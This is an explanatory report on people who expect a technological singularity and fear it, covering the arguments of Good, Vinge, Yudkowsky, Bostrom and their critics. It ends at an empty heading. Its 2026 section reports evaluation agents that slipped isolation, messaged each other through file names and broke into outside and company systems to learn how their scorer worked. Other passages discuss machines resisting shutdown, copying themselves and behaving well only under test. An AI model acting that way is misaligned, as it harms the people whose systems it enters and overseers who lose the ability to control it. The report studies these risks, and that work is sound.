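# People who expect a technological singularity and fear it: their reasons, their science fiction and their estimates of catastrophe

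## What the singularity is, and who fears it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines more intelligent than people drive technological change so fast, or in such strange directions, that people can no longer foresee or control it. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, credits the term to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer who used it in a 1983 magazine article. A 1993 paper by Vinge and a 2005 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Near*, later popularized it. People who expect a singularity start from much the same forecast, but some look forward to cures for every disease and an end to poverty, while others think it may kill everyone.

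### Three meanings of one word

People who argue about the singularity often mean different things by it. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted these ideas into three "schools", each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim. He co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 and is now probably the best known of the people who fear the singularity.

The school he called accelerating change holds that people expect about as much change in future as they have seen in their own lifetimes, and that this is too little because advances in technology speed up further advances. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves, which would let forecasters date inventions that do not yet exist. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the idea to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated a "Law of Acceleration"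 from the doubling rate of coal extraction. Kurzweil, its best-known advocate today, accepts that any single technology grows quickly and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, but he argues that a successor always takes over on a steeper curve and that the whole chain adds up to steady exponential growth. On that basis he expects the singularity, by which he means a fusion of human and machine intelligence, in the mid-2040s.

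Vinge's idea is a limit on prediction, which Yudkowsky labelled the event horizon. On this view, human brains have produced all technology so far, and once something smarter does so, the future becomes different in kind. In the strong version, nobody can say anything about that future, because predicting a smarter mind requires being as smart as it is. To know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, for example, a person would have to play as well as Deep Blue. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge wrote that AI, computer networks, brain–computer interfaces or biology might produce the superhuman mind, and that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

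An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems, so that capability rises very quickly. The idea comes from the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

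Whether such a loop accelerates or dies out depends on *k*, the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. Yudkowsky compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction. If the improvements are of similar size, the total after *n* rounds is 1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ⁿ. If *k* is 0.9, the total approaches ten but never passes it. If *k* is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone brings more than a hundred improvements, and growth continues until it reaches a physical limit. The strong claim of this school is that *k* is above 1.

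Chalmers set out Good's reasoning as premises and a conclusion. He calls a machine more intelligent than any human AI+, and calls it AI++, or superintelligence, if it is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. (In looser everyday use, a superintelligence is any system that far outperforms the best humans at almost every intellectual task.) He argues that there will be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++, so there will be AI++ unless a "defeater" intervenes, such as a war or a decision to stop. Chalmers acknowledges that the argument assumes intelligence can be measured and compared across systems. Many critics reject this assumption. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney, whom The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes, deny that humans and machines are climbing a "single ladder".

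Chalmers also separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which the designers only get faster. If computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers are computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and infinitely many doublings fit within four years. Physics rules out infinite speed, but it still allows very large speedups. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes separate feedback loops for AI software, chip technology and chip production. Researchers can train a new model much faster than anyone can build a chip factory, so the software loop would probably close first, and it might be enough by itself to produce an intelligence explosion.

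The three schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. For example, a forecaster might predict what 2099 will be like by extending Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of superhuman machines. That contradicts Vinge, who held that no such prediction is possible, and Good's successors, who think progress would then outpace the old curve. Yudkowsky complained that people mashed the schools together into "Singularity paste".

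*AI singularity explained* (Shivam) collects statements from mid-2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that "we are now, like, in the singularity", Elon Musk agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was only in its "foothills". In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus objected that none of the executives had defined the term. He tried several definitions and found that the present met none of them. That October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quoted Vinge to an audience of economists and bankers (*In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, Clark 2026). But he mainly told them to expect faster progress across all of science, which is closer to accelerating change than to Vinge's wall. Whichever definition is used, only evidence can settle whether a feedback loop has started.

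### Which meanings carry a threat

One can perhaps predict the date of the singularity from the accelerating growth of computing power, but not whether anyone will survive it. Kurzweil also believes it will end well, which does not follow from the growth itself. Fisher and Severini say he treats the singularity as humanity's "destiny" and expects intelligence to spread from Earth and saturate the universe.

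A limit on prediction is a reason for unease, but a strict version of it undercuts fear as much as hope, because someone who can know nothing about the world after the singularity cannot know that it will be lethal. Vinge did not hold the strict version. He listed the physical extinction of the human race as one possibility, and thought it might not be the scariest, since minds much like ours could live on as specialised components inside larger systems. His reasons for worry had little to do with unpredictability. He argued that a superhuman machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, and that competition would drive people to build one even if every government were in deadly fear of it. He also did not think its makers could lock it up, because a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would have years, by its own clock, to think of "helpful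 advice" that happened to set it free.

The intelligence explosion comes closest to a threat, because it would leave people little time to correct a mistake and would end with a machine they could not overpower. Good knew that nothing in his loop determines what that machine would aim at. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control, a condition Vinge quotes. Earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that the explosion might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Even so, he opened his 1965 paper with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Vinge complained that Good had captured the runaway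 without pursuing "its most disturbing consequences".

Researchers now use the term "alignment" for the task Good described in 1959, which is making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend or value. They usually fear that a failure of alignment would pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Vinge's future of minds as components would be such a loss. Fear of the singularity therefore depends on two beliefs, one about how powerful machines will become and another about whether alignment will succeed.

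### Two questions that define the group

Fisher and Severini make a similar distinction. They point out that the question of whether AI will transform society comes before the question of whether the transformation will help or harm, and that public debate tends to skip to the second. More narrowly, the two questions are whether a person expects an intelligence explosion and whether they expect it to go well.

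Kurzweil expects a singularity and thinks it will turn out well. UnHerd called him equally optimistic about the pace of change and its outcome. Yudkowsky listed himself in 2007 as an advocate of the intelligence explosion. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states the outcome he expects. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a singularity. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, much as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it.

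| Group | Expects an intelligence explosion? | Expects it to go well? | Example | Where the view appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful believers | Yes | Yes, probably | Ray Kurzweil | UnHerd; Fisher and Severini |
| Worried believers | Yes | No, or not safely enough | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky; *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
| Sceptics | No, or they find the idea useless | Does not arise | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | *AI as Normal Technology* |

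Kurzweil doesn't quite fit his row. He expects machines to pass human intelligence, but he argues from long-run curves and expects people to merge with the machines, whereas Good imagined the machines leaving people behind. Among the sceptics, Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose data Kurzweil used, thinks that Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. The philosopher Margaret Boden doubted that anyone can usefully predict technology so far ahead. Marcus's essay is weaker scepticism, since a person can deny that the singularity has arrived and still think that it will.

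The second question also has no simple yes-or-no answer. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in five expects, strictly speaking, that things will go well, but may still think about little besides extinction. The worried believers are therefore the people who expect an explosion and think catastrophe likely enough to be their main concern, whether or not they think it the most likely outcome.

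### Cases that strain the definition

Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born researcher who spent years trying to build artificial brains, is an unusual case among them. In *The Artilect War* (2005) he predicted that humanity would split over whether to build "artilects", his word for godlike artificial intellects. "Cosmists" would want to build them, "Terrans" would want to stop it, and a war between the two sides would kill billions. De Garis counts as a worried believer because he expected a catastrophe and wrote a book about it. But he sided, with misgivings, with the Cosmists, because he thought the machines might be worth the war. Most worried believers would find that monstrous. Their forecasts are fairly similar to his but their values differ, so a definition based on forecasts doesn't distinguish him from them.

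The heads of the AI laboratories are harder to classify. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it and went on building. Two years earlier, in an essay that Fisher and Severini quote, Altman had promised a future both "unimaginably great" and "unstoppable". In his speech, Clark spoke of "potentially great peril" before turning to the benefits, and in his introduction to the published text he wrote of being clear about his own "culpability". Vinge's argument from competition offers one explanation for warning of danger while continuing to build, though critics may suspect more cynically that such warnings are good for business. In July 2026 more than 1,100 researchers at the leading companies asked governments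 to prepare ways of slowing AI development. Shivam reports that one of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". A person can believe that and keep building while badly frightened. The definition depends on what people think, and a signature on a one-sentence statement is weak evidence of that. On their public record the laboratory heads look more like hopeful believers who concede a grave risk than like Yudkowsky's allies, though the distinction is unclear and some of them may belong with Yudkowsky.

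Some people fear AI but don't expect an intelligence explosion. Many of them worry about jobs, surveillance or the concentration of power, and regard talk of superintelligence as a distraction. They count as sceptics in this report, however alarmed they are. A smaller number think AI could cause a catastrophe without ever improving itself. Yudkowsky has moved some way towards this view, and now thinks that ordinary work by human engineers may produce dangerously capable systems before any self-improving loop begins. He still belongs among those who expect a singularity and fear it, because he expects machine intelligence to far exceed human intelligence. An explosion also doesn't have to be sudden. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects a gradual start but has still called an intelligence explosion "very likely".

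### "Singularitarian" and "doomer"

People who expect a singularity and fear it have had two names, and neither fits them now. Mark Potts, who wrote as Mark Plus and belonged to the Extropians, a circle of technological optimists, coined "singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in a singularity. The word soon narrowed to mean someone who thinks a singularity is desirable if people guide it well and who works to bring it about. Yudkowsky used it in that sense in *The Singularitarian Principles* in 2000, before he came to doubt that great intelligence would bring benevolence. Many of today's worried believers started out in the same circles and once accepted the label. Yudkowsky's institute ran an annual Singularity Summit from 2006 to 2012, then dropped the word from its own name and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

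The word "doomer" circulated on internet forums in the 2000s as a name for people who expected dwindling oil supplies to bring down industrial society. Critics of AI pessimism later applied it to the pessimists. Some people who fear the singularity jokingly call themselves doomers, but many dislike the word because it suggests certainty and resignation. Most of them put the probability of catastrophe, their "p(doom)", below 100 per cent and campaign to reduce it.

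## Why the same forecast leads some people to fear

Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both expect machines to become far more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky fears the prospect because he accepts an argument with five premises:

1. AI systems will be able to improve themselves, or design better successors, quickly.
2. A highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
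3. Very different goals would give such a system the same sub-goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources (instrumental convergence).
4. Training does not reliably give a system the goals its makers intend.
5. The first serious failure may be impossible to correct.

Good supplied the idea of rapid self-improvement. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later worked out what goals a self-improving machine might pursue. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, presents the whole argument for general readers and concludes that any superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Many people who expect a singularity and fear it are less sure of the individual steps and conclude only that the danger is serious.

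### Can AI improve itself quickly?

Until recently there was very little evidence about how much each improvement in AI helps with the next one. In *When AI Builds Itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it added that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic sells Claude and used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervised the work. But generous ratings would probably have inflated the February figure too, so they explain the 26 per cent figure better than they explain the increase.

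The share of research done by machines is also different from the gain in speed. Suppose that research consists of tasks done in sequence, and that machines do 26 per cent of it instantly while people do the rest at their old pace. Research then goes 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. At 90 per cent it goes ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. In 2026, Cunningham and others judged the feedback loops "not currently strong enough" for a runaway. The arithmetic is consistent with that judgement, but also with a sudden change later, because most of the acceleration comes when machines do nearly all the work.

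The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), doubts that the loop would run away. He thinks it is extraordinary to claim that intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate, and that defenders of the claim have offered little evidence for it. Good ideas get harder to find. For example, keeping up Moore's law now takes more than eighteen times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research also can't go faster than its slowest necessary step, such as running an experiment or building a factory. And exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in what computers can do, as in chess and weather forecasting.

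Defenders of the loop reply that AI would supply the extra researchers. Whether that speeds up progress depends on *r*, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of the total research put into it. If AI systems do the research, every doubling in efficiency also doubles the workforce, so progress speeds up when *r* is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1. Thorstad gives good reasons to expect *r* to fall eventually, but they don't establish that it is below 1 today. If Yudkowsky's more recent view is right, a dangerous system might be possible without the loop.

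### Can a very intelligent machine have any goal?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and a system could have a great deal of that skill and use it to make paperclips. The thesis contradicts many people's assumption that a machine wise enough to outthink humanity would also be wise enough to treat it well.

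The computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts that AI is progressing quickly but rejects what he calls the "Orthodox" account of doom. He points out in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that the paperclip machine would have to master human moral philosophy, if only to deceive people, and yet never use it to question the paperclips. He thinks this is possible but not obvious. Bostrom argues in defence that knowing what people value is different from valuing it. A good confidence trickster, for example, understands his victims' feelings very well. Bostrom also thinks the thesis could hold even if there were objective moral truths, because an agent might know them and not care.

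That defence works, but it only concerns which minds are possible. The orthogonality thesis removes a reason for comfort without establishing how likely a bad goal is. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, the effective altruist writer Arepo recalls publishing an essay which argued that the thesis did not support the case for doom. Several readers replied that the case really depended on instrumental convergence (Arepo, 2026).

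### Why would a machine seek power?

Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) opens with a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. "Without special precautions, it will resist being turned off," he wrote, and it will also try to copy itself and acquire resources. It would do these things only because it can't win games while switched off and would play better with more computers. Bostrom generalised the point, arguing that agents with a wide range of final goals would try to preserve themselves, protect their goals from alteration, and gain intelligence, technology and resources.

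The argument requires only a machine that pursues a goal competently. The machine needn't be conscious, as the journalist Drew Clark notes in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*. A critic of AI pessimism argued that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. A reader of Richard Hanania's newsletter replied with an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine told to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, takes over the Earth's resources to build more computers.

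Alex Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose a robot can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among ten others. If someone assigns values to the eleven outcomes at random, the best one will be among the ten in ten cases out of eleven. With *n* outcomes available if the robot stays on, the share is *n*/(*n* + 1). Under most goals, the robot therefore does better by staying on, because that keeps more options open.

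However, the theorem is about perfect planners with randomly chosen goals, and Turner has since warned against applying it to trained networks. Another philosopher, J. Dmitri Gallow, used decision theory to test Bostrom's list in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He found that agents with random desires would have some bias towards preserving those desires and keeping their choices open, but none towards the other items on the list. He concluded that this supports Bostrom's fears only weakly. Arepo complains that people define instrumental convergence so loosely that it hardly predicts anything.

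People also disagree about whether machines have goals at all. Yudkowsky and Soares say that whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win depends on how the reader defines the word, and that it plays winning moves either way. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that the answer affects what one should predict. Yudkowsky and Soares seem right about chess, since Stockfish guards its queen whether or not it wants anything. But Stockfish has never tried to protect its power supply, because it plans only over chess positions. Instrumental convergence applies only to systems that plan over the real world, including their own place in it. Companies are now building agents that do more of this planning, because customers want long tasks done without supervision.

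### Does training instil the intended goals?

A machine with the right goals could have all the sub-goals on Bostrom's list and still be harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore rely heavily on the claim that nobody knows how to choose a machine's goals. They say that developers "grow" modern AI systems rather than build them. A training program adjusts billions of numbers, a little at a time, so that the system's outputs score better. This selects for behaviour, and different goals may produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour afterwards. Their main analogy is with evolution. Natural selection gave people a taste for sweetness because sweet foods provided energy, and people then invented sweeteners that provide none.

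The AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected to an earlier version of this argument from inside the movement. He had been director of research at Yudkowsky's institute and was trying to build a machine with general intelligence himself. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), he described the "Scary Idea" as the belief that anyone who built such a machine without first proving its design safe would very likely end the human race. He accepted that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. But he argued that people would design the machine's mind, teach it and live alongside it, and he saw no proof that human values were so fragile that a rough copy of them would turn lethal. He also complained that nobody at the institute had written the argument out carefully, and he thought a useful theory of safe AI would come from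 experiments with early systems.

Goertzel was right that the space of possible minds tells us little about the minds that companies will make. But training isn't much like design, because developers choose the data and the scoring, then test the system to find out what they have made. Goertzel also looks largely right about the value of experiments, since most alignment research now consists of tests on working systems, which hardly existed in 2010. These systems have learned human concepts and manners from human writing far better than people who feared the singularity expected at the time.

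Some researchers draw hopeful conclusions from this. In *AI Alignment Is Solved?!* (Shapira), a 2023 debate, the machine-learning researcher Quintin Pope said that alignment "has been basically solved". His opponent, the podcaster Liron Shapira, replied that an observer of the Earth a million years ago could have gathered plenty of evidence about swimming fish and dam-building beavers and still have missed the species that would go to the Moon. Turner shares many of Shapira's worries, but thinks technical alignment research is going better than expected, as he told Shapira in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*.

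Shapira's analogy shows that past behaviour can mislead, but not that a system which behaves well now will probably change when it becomes more capable. If it showed that, good conduct could never count as evidence. Pope's claim fails because laboratories in 2026 still can't reliably keep their agents within the limits they set.

### What the agents did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was running many AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The agents found a way to communicate, then broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models, and into OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI did not notice until Hugging Face told it, according to the journalist Jesse Singal in *Will AI Kill You?*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have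 since reported many other break-ins by AI systems, some at government institutions.

The break-in required no malice from the agents. Singal calls it a clear, if much lower-stakes, example of what the worried believers had long described, a machine that does harm while single-mindedly pursuing its task. The journalist Fareed Zakaria, quoted in Common Dreams' *The Gordian Knot of AI Alignment*, blames the training. OpenAI had trained the agents to be persistent, collaborative and resourceful, and those qualities led them to break in. This is good evidence that sensible-looking training can produce behaviour nobody intended. It also supports a modest form of instrumental convergence, because the agents sought access and information as steps towards another goal.

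The incident is much weaker evidence for Omohundro's argument about the chess robot. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, which is very different from seeking lasting power. The agents were also doing security work, so breaking into computers was close to what OpenAI had asked them to do. An agent that books flights might never try it.

The agents did not show self-preservation, the best-known item on Bostrom's list, in the expected way. Singal reports that they passed messages in file names, and that in one message an agent asked another to go ahead with a sacrifice if it accepted "permadeath". Bostrom's theory can explain this, since an agent that cares only about a goal has no reason to protect itself when sacrificing itself would serve the goal better. But a theory that is consistent with both self-preservation and self-sacrifice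 predicts less than it first appears to. Outsiders know less about these events than they would like because OpenAI restricted METR's investigation.

### Could people correct a first failure?

Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures. Yudkowsky and Soares think this won't work for superintelligence, because researchers can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, and must then rely on them for a system that could. They compare the problem to a space probe, which engineers can test as much as they like on the ground but can't reach after launch. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described a further difficulty, the treacherous turn. A machine clever enough to recognise a test has a reason to behave well until its makers can no longer stop it, so good test results may not mean that it is safe.

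Many people reply that someone could just turn a dangerous AI off. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy lists this among many objections in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021). People who fear the singularity answer that a machine much cleverer than its operators would anticipate this and copy itself elsewhere first. But that assumes the machine is already much cleverer. If AI improves gradually, people will have time to study smaller failures and the weaker systems that caused them. Yampolskiy answers that nobody knows how fast the change will be, so it is prudent to prepare for the worst. Preparing is reasonable, but the need for caution doesn't make rapid change any more likely.

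The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, accepts that a superintelligence could probably kill everyone and treats this as their strongest point. The reviewer wishes they had spelled out and defended their other assumptions, including that any plan worth carrying out must begin now, but could not dismiss those assumptions.

Other critics think that such scenarios ignore how people would respond. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) says that accounts of humanity gradually losing control show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real societies protest, regulate and change course. Although he is criticising gradual scenarios, his point matters here too, because a failure can be corrected only if somebody tries to correct it. The reaction to the July attack supports him to some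 extent. By the end of September, OpenAI had held back its newest model over safety concerns, and Amodei had called for a global slowdown. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that people survived this failure, and that what they learned from it may not work on a far stronger system, which neither side can test in advance.

### Pinker and Alexander

Some critics object to the length of the argument more than to any single premise. Yampolskiy quotes Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, as saying that doomsday scenarios depend on a long sequence of ifs and that the apocalypse won't happen if any one of them fails. The psychologist Steven Pinker complained in 2023 of people "throwing in one dubious assumption after another" (*Steven Pinker on existential risk*, Marginal Revolution). This is a good objection to Yudkowsky's near-certainty. It is less effective against someone who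 claims only a one-in-five chance, because the probabilities of five fairly likely premises can still multiply to one in five.

In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three, challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* because he considers such debates a spectator sport, but he called most doom scenarios "preposterous", including the paperclip maximiser. One of his reasons was that worried believers treat intelligence as a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to people to an all-knowing machine. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

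Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that his argument needs nothing more sophisticated. He pointed to work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in AI systems' benchmark scores. He also cited a 2017 joke paper that "proves" no machine could ever be larger than a human because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person. He noted that Pinker had doubted further progress in 2019, 2022 and 2023, when the systems of the day failed at problems that later ones solved easily. Alexander wrote that AI progress will level off at some point, but that nobody has a good argument for why it should level off just below human ability.

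Alexander has the stronger case in this exchange. People can rank machines by general ability well enough for the argument to proceed, and Pinker's record of predictions is poor. But a ranking doesn't show what an intelligent machine would aim at, or how much it could work out without slow experiments in the world. The need for experiments was the other half of Pinker's point, and Thorstad makes a similar one. Pinker thinks that the paperclip story confuses intelligence with a wish to dominate. Omohundro meant his argument to show that no such wish is necessary, so the two sides' real disagreement is about the machine's aims.

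Pinker and Alexander disagree less about what to do. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家*, a Chinese news report on the letter, Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and he wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight. He also admits that he underestimated both the abilities of language models and the recklessness of the companies releasing them. Alexander wants more safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a parody by Robbins (2026), the fictional Rand says that both men think AI is dangerous, want governments to regulate it and oppose a ban, and that they disagree only about its nature.

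Pinker (2026) answered at much greater length in November, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, and again insisted that AI safety is different from AI doom. The AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan takes a similar position. He thinks machines may already have reached something like general intelligence, but he told Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, that he ranks extinction by AI with the possibility of aliens landing tomorrow.

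### Weighing the risk against the cost of delay

Many worried believers expect as much good from an aligned superintelligence as Kurzweil does, including cures for most diseases and very long lives. Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste* (2003) explains why they need not hurry to build it. He estimated conservatively that if people could one day settle the surrounding galaxies, every second of delay loses about 100 trillion possible human lives. He still argued that a utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, should put safety first, because extinction would lose the whole future and delay only a tiny fraction of it.

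Suppose that humanity has a future of *T* years if it survives, that each year is equally valuable, and that the chance of survival is *p*. The expected future is then *pT* years. Suppose also that waiting *d* years would raise the chance of survival by *q*. The delay breaks even when

(*p* + *q*)(*T* − *d*) = *pT*, which gives *d* = *qT*/(*p* + *q*).

If the future lasts a billion years and the risk falls by one percentage point, the break-even delay is at least 10 million years, the figure Bostrom gives, because *p* + *q* can't exceed 1. If the chance of survival starts at 80 per cent, the break-even delay is about 12 million years.

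This depends on the future being that long. Thorstad pointed out in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that a pessimist may not be entitled to assume so. If every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction, humanity can expect to survive (1 − *r*)/*r* more centuries, which is four when *r* is 20 per cent. Removing all of this century's risk raises the number to 1/*r*, or five. The gain is one century whatever *r* is, which is valuable but not astronomical. Bostrom's conclusion requires the danger to be high now and very low afterwards. Worried believers tend to expect this because an aligned superintelligence could protect people from later threats, but that is an extra assumption.

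A more common objection is that Bostrom counts people who don't exist and may never exist. About 8.3 billion people are alive today, and a little over 60 million die each year. If only people alive today count, one percentage point of extinction risk equals 83 million expected deaths. Suppose, generously, that an aligned superintelligence would prevent all of the yearly deaths. Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would then justify a delay of about 16 months, rather than the 10 million years Bostrom's count allows. Bostrom acknowledged in 2003 that people who hold this sort of view should accept only a modified version of his conclusion.

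He considered their side of the question in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which deliberately considers only the interests of existing people. For them, he argues, building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient than like Russian roulette. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. If it succeeded and gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. On these figures, building it would increase life expectancy as long as the chance of catastrophe was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

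Even so, it may be better to launch later. In a simplified version of his reasoning, a person has a 1 per cent chance of dying in the next year and faces a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe at launch. Waiting a year helps this person only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.8 of a percentage point. Someone old enough to have a 5 per cent chance of dying would need a reduction of more than four points. Bostrom found that the best plan was often to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, though he warned that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, himself a worried believer, responded under the heading "A Very Bad Paper" in *AI #156 Part 2* (Zvi).

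Bostrom's two papers disagree mainly because they count different people, but in both the value of waiting depends on how much safer each extra year would make the launch. A year of ordinary competition between laboratories may add very little safety, while a year of work on a nearly finished system might add a great deal. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all the arithmetic in the 2026 paper and still oppose going ahead, because they think death is practically certain with present methods, and that estimate exceeds even the 97 per cent threshold.

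## People who moved from hope to fear

In the late 1990s Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence to arrive as soon as possible and planned to build it himself. Good once thought such a machine would save humanity. The computer scientist Bill Joy and the neural-network researcher Geoffrey Hinton each spent decades making computers more capable before they came to fear the result. In most cases one belief changed while the person's general outlook stayed much the same, so their accounts help show which premises persuade people in practice.

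### I. J. Good

In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat connects Good's 1965 claim that human survival depends on an ultraintelligent machine with Good's work during the war. Good had been a statistician at Bletchley Park, where early computers helped break German codes, and Barrat thinks he may have hoped that a smarter machine would also save people from the dangers of the Cold War.

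In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good an award and asked him for a short biography. He wrote it in the third person, and nobody read it out at the ceremony. After Good died in 2009, his long-serving assistant Leslie Pendleton gave a copy to Barrat. In it Good recalled his opening line from 1965 and wrote that "he now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop machines from taking over, and he called people lemmings.

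Good's corrected line was a grim joke on his own sentence. Read literally, it would mean that people can die out only if they build the machine, which he can hardly have meant. His remark about competition explains his reasons better. He had always said that the machine would be a blessing only if it was docile enough to be controlled. By 1998 he seems to have decided that countries racing one another would not wait to find out whether it was docile.

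Barrat calls this a U-turn, which is too strong. In 1959, Good had already named the extermination of the human race as a possible outcome. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he emphasised the dangers of an ultraintelligent machine as well as its promise, and suggested founding an association to deal with them. He had worried for about forty years before he changed how he weighed the worry against the hope. The biography also repeats a line from 1965, that "probably Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image". In Good's original paper this was a guess that the first such machine would resemble a brain, but next to the remark about lemmings it sounds much more like a warning.

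### Vernor Vinge

Vinge's 1993 essay contains both hope and fear, so he did not move from one to the other. He wrote of his "rampant technological optimism" and, in the same sentence, admitted that he sometimes thought he would be more comfortable if the singularity were a thousand years away instead of twenty.

Vinge spent much of the essay looking for a safer way to reach the singularity. His main candidate was intelligence amplification, which means using computers, networks and brain implants to make people more intelligent. He suggested, for example, that chess tournaments should admit teams of a human and a program. He had hoped amplification would be clearly safer than AI because people would take part in the change, but by the end he was sure only that it offered more options. He worried that the first people to enhance themselves might become a sinister elite. He also thought that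 because evolution has taught humans to treat competition as deadly, a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one that grew out of a human. Most people who fear the singularity today would say almost the opposite, since they want to preserve human values and see an alien mind as the danger.

Even the best outcome troubled Vinge. If people could live for ever, a mind that never grew would resemble a tape loop after a few thousand years, and one that kept growing might lose all fellow-feeling for the person it had once been. Solving alignment would not remove this worry. He concluded that the new era would be too different to fit ordinary ideas of good and evil, which helps to explain why both hopeful and worried believers quote him.

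### Bill Joy

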